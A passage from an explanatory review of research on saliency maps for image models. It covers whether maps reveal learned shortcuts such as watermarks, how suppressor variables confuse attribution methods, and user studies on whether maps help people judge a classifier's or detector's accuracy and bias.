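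Clark and colleagues summarised this with $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in these scores that a factor explains. Whether the watermark was present in the test image explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while whether it had been a shortcut or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% or 3%. By comparison, if a method doubled the watermark's importance only when it was both visible and learned as a shortcut, and the scores had no other variation, each factor would explain a third.

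Training explained between 8% and 31% when the comparison included the networks that had never seen a watermark, so the 3% does not mean that training had almost no effect. But watermarks were brightest in the maps for those networks, which is the opposite of what a search for learned shortcuts needs. Some of this importance may be faithful, because the unfamiliar watermark lowered their AUROC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images carried one.

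### What makes the watermark bright

The researchers attribute the results mainly to salience, the visual prominence of a structure in the image. To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, they reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and light pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But in the LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP maps, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks. In the deconvolution and LRP-αβ maps, the watermark still raised the area's importance.

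This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and an average gradient of 0.5, a light pixel coded as 0.9 gets a score of 0.45, while the same pixel coded as 0.1 gets 0.05. Gradient SHAP also multiplies by this distance, and LRP-ε behaves similarly in many networks. The watermark's brightness on these maps therefore depended partly on an arbitrary choice of pixel coding and baseline.

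In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of the training data, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in lighter test images, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in darkened and lightened images only when lightness had been a shortcut in training.

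One of the study's limits is its use of absolute values, which discard information that might separate the networks. Suppose the four pixels of a small watermark have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in a network that treats it as evidence for "dog", and 0.2, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 in one that does not. The average absolute value is 0.2 in both cases, but the signed values add up to 0.8 for the first network and 0 for the second. For integrated gradients, this sum is the watermark's total contribution to the score, so it would have been a natural quantity to compare.

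The networks were also all small convolutional ones, and the methods ran with default settings. The researchers did not test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, or any method that masks parts of the image, such as RISE or iGOS++. Masking methods may do better, because removing a watermark that does not affect a network's score should not change the score, and the size penalty in iGOS++ would discourage marking it. This is only a prediction, and the chest X-ray case, in which iGOS++ found a printed letter, does not settle it, because there was no matching network known to ignore the letter.

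Even so, given the study's results, a bright watermark on a map from one of these five methods is not enough to show that the network learned a shortcut, although such maps are commonly used as evidence of one.

### Features that help without being informative

Clark and colleagues had another reason to expect watermarks to be bright in the maps for networks trained with watermarks on half of each class. A watermark that covers part of a dog changes the dog's pixels. A network could estimate the watermark from the background and subtract it from the dog. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable, like the shadow described earlier, because it is unrelated to the label but useful for correcting another input.

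Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple case with two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ a disturbance. Suppose $s$ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and $d$ is extra light, either 0 or 2. The first input is the brightness of the animal and the second is the brightness of the wall behind it. All four combinations are equally common:

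| Animal | Extra light | $x_1$ (animal) | $x_2$ (wall) | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The wall alone gives no information about the animal. The first input alone allows 75% accuracy at best, because a value of 1 can mean either animal. Subtracting the wall from the first input gives the right answer every time. The gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the wall, so a map of absolute values colours them equally. In the last row, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns 1 to the first input and −2 to the wall, which makes the wall look more important even though it is uninformative on its own.

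In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a range of methods on a problem with two inputs and found that most of them give the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP among the methods that do this, along with faithfulness tests that remove pixels. In the last row of the table, replacing the wall's value with 0 changes the prediction from cat to dog, so a map scores better on a deletion test if it marks the wall. iGOS++ also tests necessity, so it would probably mark suppressors too.

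Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. For linear models, a method called Pattern measures how each input varies with the model's output across the data. It satisfies the property in the example, where the covariance with the output is 1 for the animal and 0 for the wall. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to other models with PatternLocal, which fits a simple linear model near one image, then measures how the features of similar training images vary with that linear model's output. On synthetic images with known answers, they found that PatternLocal marked fewer irrelevant areas than the other methods they tested.

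*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that judging each feature alone misses information that exists only in combinations of features. If the label depends on whether two patches have the same colour, neither patch is informative alone, but together they determine the label. A method that marked only features that are informative by themselves would mark neither patch.

### Does the model use the wall?

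Whether the model uses the wall depends on what changes. Editing only the wall's pixels changes the output, so the model uses the wall in the senses of sensitivity and necessity. Turning up the light in the room brightens both the animal and the wall, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues emphasise this second kind of change when they question whether such a model "uses" the feature.

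Both descriptions are accurate. As with the shadow, the model depends on the wall but does not treat a bright wall as evidence for a dog. The distinction matters to a developer because retraining a model to ignore a shortcut can make it more reliable, whereas preventing this model from using the wall would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 75%. Depending on the wall can still cause failures, for example if a new camera crops it out. PatternLocal's map would not show this risk, because it is designed to leave the wall blank.

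A saliency map alone cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. Counting how often the feature appears with each label can show whether it is informative, and comparing test sets, as in the watermark study, can show whether the model uses it as evidence.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests lighting as a plausible example in image classification. The watermark study found little sign of suppression. If suppression had been the main cause, the maps for networks trained with watermarks on half of the images in each class should have marked the watermark more strongly than the maps for networks that had never seen one, but they marked it less.

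### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who did not know where to look could use a map to notice a shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the shortcut. They classified a network as biased if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted feature.

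They compared maps using SSIM, where 1 means identical. The ideal map of a biased network marks only the planted feature. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity to this ideal map was:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The biased network's maps highlighted the tag, but the normal network's maps resembled the same ideal map almost as closely. For dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was slightly closer to it (0.76 against 0.71). These results support the watermark study and include two methods it did not test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A mostly blank map can also score well because the ideal map is blank outside the tag, so the difference between the two networks is more informative than either score.

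Adebayo and colleagues also made maps of images without the tag, since a user might inspect only such images. On hand X-rays, the maps of the biased and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so the bias barely changed them. For the other three methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they consider weak. These maps did differ, but a user normally has no normal network to compare with.

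The shortcut in Birchfield's network was easier to detect on clean images, perhaps because the marker always appeared in the same corner and there were only two classes. An empty corner was therefore strong evidence for "cat". The hand X-rays had five classes, so a missing tag ruled out only one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, but it is more hopeful, and argues that some methods may be able to detect a shortcut the user does not know about. A developer can use a detectable difference between the two sets of explanations only if they have, or can train, a network without the shortcut.

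The blurred background was the hardest shortcut to find, and all four methods had trouble indicating it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there. A heatmap can mark the background, but it cannot show that the blur matters rather than the grass or the sky.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. The user has to choose images that contain the suspected feature and make maps for the class that feature accompanies. In their experiment with 200 people, participants who had no warning about possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the biased models with any of the explanations.

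## Whether maps help people judge how accurate a model is

Deletion scores and randomisation tests compare a map with a model, but they don't measure whether the map helps the person looking at it, who usually wants to know when the model will be right. To test this, researchers show maps to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups judge the model.

Many of these experiments measure simulatability, how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new image and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an image and the model's output for it, then predicts whether a change, such as covering a car's wheel, would alter that output.

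Judging a model can also mean choosing the better of two models, estimating how often one model is right, or noticing that it is biased. A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. Someone who expects it to be right every time predicts the outcome correctly for 80 images, but overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Someone who picks 80 images at random and expects it to be right only on those estimates its accuracy perfectly, but predicts the outcome correctly for only about 68 images (64 that the classifier gets right and 4 that it gets wrong).

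### Learning how a detector behaves

In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether maps help people learn how an object detector behaves. The team, which is not the one behind I-GOS, recruited 68 people aged 18 to 30 from a university. They used YOLO-v5s, a fast one-stage detector, on photographs of unusual driving scenes, choosing ones on which it made many mistakes, with about as many misses as false alarms.

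Participants did two prediction tasks, went through a training phase, and then repeated the tasks on new photographs. In the forward task, boxes marked the real vehicles, and participants clicked on the ones they thought the detector would find and on anything else they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In the counterfactual task, they saw a photograph of a vehicle that the detector had found, then the same photograph with a block of coloured noise covering a twentieth of the vehicle's box. They judged whether the detector's output would change.

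In the training phase, participants saw 32 photographs with the detector's hits outlined in green, its misses in blue and its false alarms in red. One group saw only these outlines. The other could also switch to a saliency map made with FullGrad-CAM++, which resembles HiResCAM but sets negative gradients to 0.

| What participants judged | After training | Added benefit of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects would be false alarms | Better | None found |
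| Whether covering a part would change the output | Better | None found |
| Which real vehicles would be hits and which misses | No better | None found |
| How the detector's performance varied across photographs | No better | None found |

Seeing the detector's outputs therefore taught people something, but seeing the maps as well taught them nothing more that the study could measure.

Participants marked more objects as false alarms after training, which may explain some of their improvement at finding them. Qi and colleagues scored participants by the share of real false alarms they found, and someone who marks more objects will find more of these by chance, even without better judgement.

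The last row of the table concerns the detector's recall and precision. At first, participants expected the detector to perform much as they had when searching for vehicles themselves. Training weakened this belief, but their new beliefs were no more accurate. Qi and colleagues call this an illusory sense of understanding.

Their measure of these beliefs, cosine similarity, compares the pattern across photographs and ignores the overall level. If the detector found 20%, 40% and 30% of the vehicles in three photographs, and a participant guessed 40%, 80% and 60%, the similarity would be perfect even though every guess was double the true figure. The result is therefore good evidence that participants did not learn which scenes were hard for the detector, but weaker evidence about whether they could estimate its overall accuracy.

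### Why the maps added nothing

Qi and colleagues suggest that people already look at the areas the detector uses. They recorded participants' eye movements during the prediction tasks and turned them into maps of human attention. In a deletion test, removing the areas people had looked at lowered the detector's confidence about as much as removing the areas the saliency maps marked. The two groups also looked at similar places during training. A map that highlights the outline and wheels of a car adds little if people already look there.

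The deletion scores of the two kinds of map also correlated at 0.79 across photographs in the forward task. Part of this agreement may come from the photographs, because a small, distant car is easy to erase with almost any map. Scoring a random map on the same photographs would have shown how much of the agreement comes from them.

A simpler explanation for misses is that FullGrad-CAM++ starts from the detector's output, so its maps do not explain objects that the detector failed to find. Qi and colleagues had predicted for this reason that maps would help more with false alarms than with misses. A D-RISE map made from the true box of a missed vehicle might have been more useful. But the blue outlines had already shown participants which vehicles the detector missed, and this did not help them predict new misses either.

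The study tested one detector and one kind of map. Its sample size was chosen to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The idea that detectors and people rely on similar features came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked people's eyes while they searched two sets of 160 driving scenes for vehicles. For YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, maps of where people looked were generally more faithful than gradient-based saliency maps, meaning that they better identified what the detector needed.

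Liu and colleagues then developed HAG-XAI, a method that learns to make saliency maps resemble human attention. It starts from the model's activations and gradients, as Grad-CAM does, and learns how to rescale, combine and blur them. The maps were more plausible for detectors and for the classifiers ResNet-50 and Xception. They were also more faithful for the detectors, but less faithful for the two classifiers.

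This difference makes sense if detectors use roughly the same evidence as people and classifiers often do not. A classifier can get the right label from a patch of texture or background, and a map trained to be human-like will tend to make such evidence less prominent. The same could happen with an unusual detector, such as one that relies on a watermark. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human-like explanations increased trust, but they evaluated their own maps by plausibility and faithfulness. If people trust a classifier's maps more when they are more human-like, they would be putting more trust in less faithful maps.

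### Choosing the better detector

People can sometimes tell from maps which of two detectors is stronger. Petsiuk and colleagues made D-RISE maps for YOLOv3 and for YOLOv3-Tiny, a smaller version. On COCO, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision of 55.3%, and YOLOv3-Tiny had 33.1%. They selected 242 objects that both detectors had identified correctly, so that raters could not judge from the predictions which detector was stronger. Five people from a pool of 32 crowd workers rated each pair of maps without knowing which detector was which.

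Participants preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of cases and the weaker detector's in 27.4%, and had no preference in the remaining 22.4%. When they did have a preference, it was for the stronger detector's map about 65% of the time. The maps therefore contain some information about a detector's quality, even when its predictions are correct.

However, as Petsiuk and colleagues describe in their supplement, participants chose the more reasonable explanation, not the more accurate detector. They may have preferred maps that were tidier or more closely centred on the object. That preference would identify the stronger detector if stronger detectors tend to produce such maps, but it would fail with a strong detector that relies on context outside the bounding box. The result is also an average over many pairs, so one pair of maps would be a poor basis for choosing a detector.

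Preferences are even less informative when people compare methods for explaining the same detector. In the user study for DExT, Padmanabhan and colleagues had participants rank maps made with four gradient methods, and guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad ranked highest. Participants also compared four ways of displaying the maps of several objects in one picture, and clearly preferred a polygon around each object's most important pixels.

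The preference for polygons is useful for designing displays. But people preferring guided backpropagation is not evidence that the method is faithful, since its maps can look almost the same for a trained classifier and a random one. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that their deletion and insertion tests also favoured this method. Sharp edges on the main object could explain both results, because they may please viewers and also score well in such tests.

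### Predicting a classifier's output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which maps made people slightly better at predicting a classifier's output. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's output. The network had correctly recognised the object in six of these, missed it in three and falsely reported it in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these 12 examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging.

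Participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference, less than one question in 14, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing participants the network's scores for each class had no significant effect.

The predictions were poor partly because participants trusted the network too much. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs, or 42.9%. Someone who expected it to be wrong every time would have scored 57.1%, better than the average participant without maps. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct outputs, 46.9% of the false reports and 36.7% of the misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design was not suited to comparing these outcomes, but the pattern matches the difficulty people had with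 YOLO-v5s's misses.

The maps affected what participants paid attention to. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants who saw maps mostly named features that a map can highlight, such as legs, ears and outlines. These made up 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned colour, background or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from general properties such as contrast and brightness, which can affect a network but have no location to highlight.

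Qi and colleagues contrast this benefit with their own result and conclude that the value of maps depends on the task. But this contrast is uncertain. An advantage of 5.6 points is about half a standard deviation in the scores of Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants. By a rough calculation that assumes a correlation of 0.5 between scores before and after training, a study of the same size and design as Qi and colleagues' would miss an advantage that large nearly half the time. Maps may therefore give a similarly small benefit with both kinds of model.

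Heatmaps also helped little in the counterfactual task described earlier, which used partly hidden photographs. Students who saw I-GOS or Grad-CAM maps scored only slightly above chance.

### Similar images instead of maps

A user often has to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), showed 320 people a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three training images from the predicted class that the classifier represented as most similar to the photograph. Another group saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, made by a separate network that had no access to the classifier.

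A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, also with wrong labels. The figures are the average percentages of correct decisions:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
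| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar images were the most helpful addition. One photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, had the label "lorikeet". The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label. The lorikeets in the training images had a blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked, so a person who knew neither species could see that the label was wrong.

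For dog breeds, every group scored below the roughly 67% they would have got by rejecting every label. People shown extremal perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than people shown only the model's confidence. This was largely due to the adversarial dog images, for which the wrong label often named a similar-looking breed. A heatmap over the dog's body, or three pictures of a nearly identical breed, made the wrong label more convincing.

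This mix of photographs contained far more errors than a user would normally meet, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated results for ordinary photographs by weighting each kind by how often it occurs. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts any label above a fixed level of confidence. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People who saw heatmaps did 6 to 8 percentage points better than the rule. On photographs of dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse than that with confidence alone or with any heatmap, but reached 82.9% when they saw similar images.

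The heatmaps on ordinary ImageNet photographs therefore seem to have helped a little. But the heatmap made without the classifier also helped, so the gain cannot come entirely from information about what the classifier used. That heatmap may have drawn people's attention to the object, or made them more cautious, since people who saw it rejected more labels than the other groups.

Expertise did not make Grad-CAM more useful. Five machine learning researchers who saw Grad-CAM maps made 68.0% of decisions correctly, and six who saw similar images made 76.7%, though these groups are too small for a firm comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that matched human-drawn boxes led to better decisions. People's accuracy had correlations of −0.12 to 0.22 with several measures of this match, including the pointing game, so a map that locates the object accurately is not necessarily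 more helpful.

### Estimating overall accuracy

Maps can change how accurate people think a classifier is, even when they can see how often it is right. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could count the errors. Some groups of students saw labels that were correct for 95% of the photographs, and others saw labels that were correct for 70%.

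The researchers drew the highlights by hand. Some students saw highlights on eyes, ears and snouts, others saw them on background or nondescript patches of fur, and the rest saw none. The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right on each of 50 new photographs and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Students who saw the odd highlights underestimated the classifier's accuracy by both measures, whether it was right 95% or 70% of the time. Estimates with sensible highlights were similar to those without any highlights, so in this experiment a sensible-looking explanation did not make the classifier seem more accurate than it was.

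The students who doubted the classifier after seeing odd highlights may have had good reason. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on a dog indoors, so doubt is sensible when the new photographs come from a different collection, but here they came from the same one. A faithful map that looks odd, such as one that marks the poles when a detector finds skis, could therefore make people underestimate how accurate a model is on ordinary photographs.

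Real maps differ only slightly in how well they help people estimate a model's accuracy. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps and estimated what percentage of that class's images ResNet-50 labels correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. Each participant saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME).

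| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions for single images | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 0.127 | 0.901 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 0.069 | 0.850 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 0.128 | 0.874 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than LIME or guided backpropagation, and to better predictions for single images than LIME. Kares and colleagues had expected guided backpropagation to do best because they thought people would find edges easier to interpret than coloured areas. Participants reported about the same trust and satisfaction with all three methods, so asking them which maps they found useful would not have revealed the difference.

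The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the methods helped. Someone who guessed the same reasonable figure for every class, without seeing a map, might have come just as close. Even with Grad-CAM, people's estimates were off by an average of 18 points, so they could not reliably tell a class with 70% accuracy from one with 85%.

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, but Grad-CAM was more useful to participants. Kares and colleagues also compared automatic scores with participants' estimates within each method. Lower (better) deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but higher (better) insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. These associations rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so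 one or two unusual classes could have produced some of them.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on trust in a medical classifier, reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Each of the 418 people in a representative UK sample saw 15 images of skin lesions. With each image came the classifier's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data, and an integrated gradients map with an outline drawn by an expert. Trust is well calibrated if it is high when the classifier performs well and low when it does not, so the researchers compared people's ratings with the classifier's performance on the cases they saw.

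Before they began, participants received one of five introductions. The most extensive showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the prediction and the map. Only this introduction reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases. The set of 15 cases that participants saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

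People's calibration did not improve as they worked through the cases. One likely reason is that they did not learn the true diagnoses, so they could not check whether their trust had been justified. They also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. Everyone saw the maps, so the experiment cannot isolate the maps' effect. It does show that seeing a map and two scores over 15 cases is not enough for people to learn how far to trust a classifier.

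Ventura and colleagues deliberately included cases in which these cues disagreed. In one, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the map overlapped the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was 11. Someone relying on the map would have seen a confident prediction based on the right part of the skin, with no sign that the image was unlike the classifier's training images.

### Spotting a biased model

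Maps can mislead people who are looking for bias. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained three face-recognition models on synthetic faces. The fair model's training data was balanced. In the data for the two biased models, either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people compared LRP maps from the fair model and a biased one in 32 trials.

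When the dark-skinned faces had been frontal only, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When the light-skinned faces had been frontal only, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence did not reliably indicate which model was fair.

This bias is hard to show on a heatmap because it has no location in the image. The models were trained on too few poses for one group of faces, and a bright patch on the nose or eyes does not reveal that. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that maps alone do not reliably expose biased training and can mislead non-experts. Testing each model's accuracy on both groups of faces, in several poses, would check for the bias directly.

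In the earlier experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, people who were not warned about a visible shortcut also did not reliably reject biased models, even though such a shortcut should be easier to spot.

### When maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, most of them on image classifiers. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and worsened performance in 14. These counts overlap because many studies found different effects in different conditions.

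The counts are a rough guide. A study that found a benefit in one condition and harm in five others counts once as a benefit and once as a harm. Müller also included studies regardless of their quality, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The review includes several of the experiments described above, such as those by Alqaraawi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, so its conclusions are not independent of theirs.

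Müller's more useful finding is that the effect depends on what a person has to work out. A map shows where the evidence is but not how the model used it, so it helps when knowing the location is enough to answer the question. Three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which Müller discusses, show this well because participants in all three had to predict the classifier's output. Maps helped when the classifier was biased and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when it kept confusing two similar species of fox, where the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost identical.

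The evidence that maps help was most consistent for finding bugs and biases. With maps, people were more likely to notice that a model relied on an artefact and less likely to recommend a biased model. Professional developers also said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model used, but they sometimes stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem in a few images. A bias that is not tied to a particular part of the image, such as the missing poses in the face-recognition experiment, is harder to find with maps.

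When people judged the model, maps usually helped more with wrong predictions than with correct ones. People who find a photograph easy to classify tend to assume that the model will classify it correctly, and a map that highlights the background can correct this assumption. When people classified the image themselves with the model's help, maps helped more if the model was right. In Sayres and colleagues' study of medical diagnosis, maps helped doctors recognise disease that was present but also led them to see disease in healthy patients.

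In several studies, people did about as well with distorted maps, or maps that highlighted the wrong areas, as with good ones, perhaps because the location of the evidence was irrelevant to the task. Good maps sometimes did harm, because people who saw the right part of an image highlighted tended to accept the prediction whether or not it was correct. The skin-lesion case with a well-placed map and a low reliability score could lead people to make the same mistake.

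Ordinary saliency maps did worse than an extended version or another kind of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. Müller points out that many of these studies were designed to show the advantages of a new method. Still, the most promising combinations add information that a map lacks. For example, they pair the highlighted area with similar training images, so that a person can see both which area the model used as evidence and what it may have identified that area as.

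Müller also notes that user studies have rarely separated misses from false alarms, although research on other warning systems suggests that the two affect people very differently.
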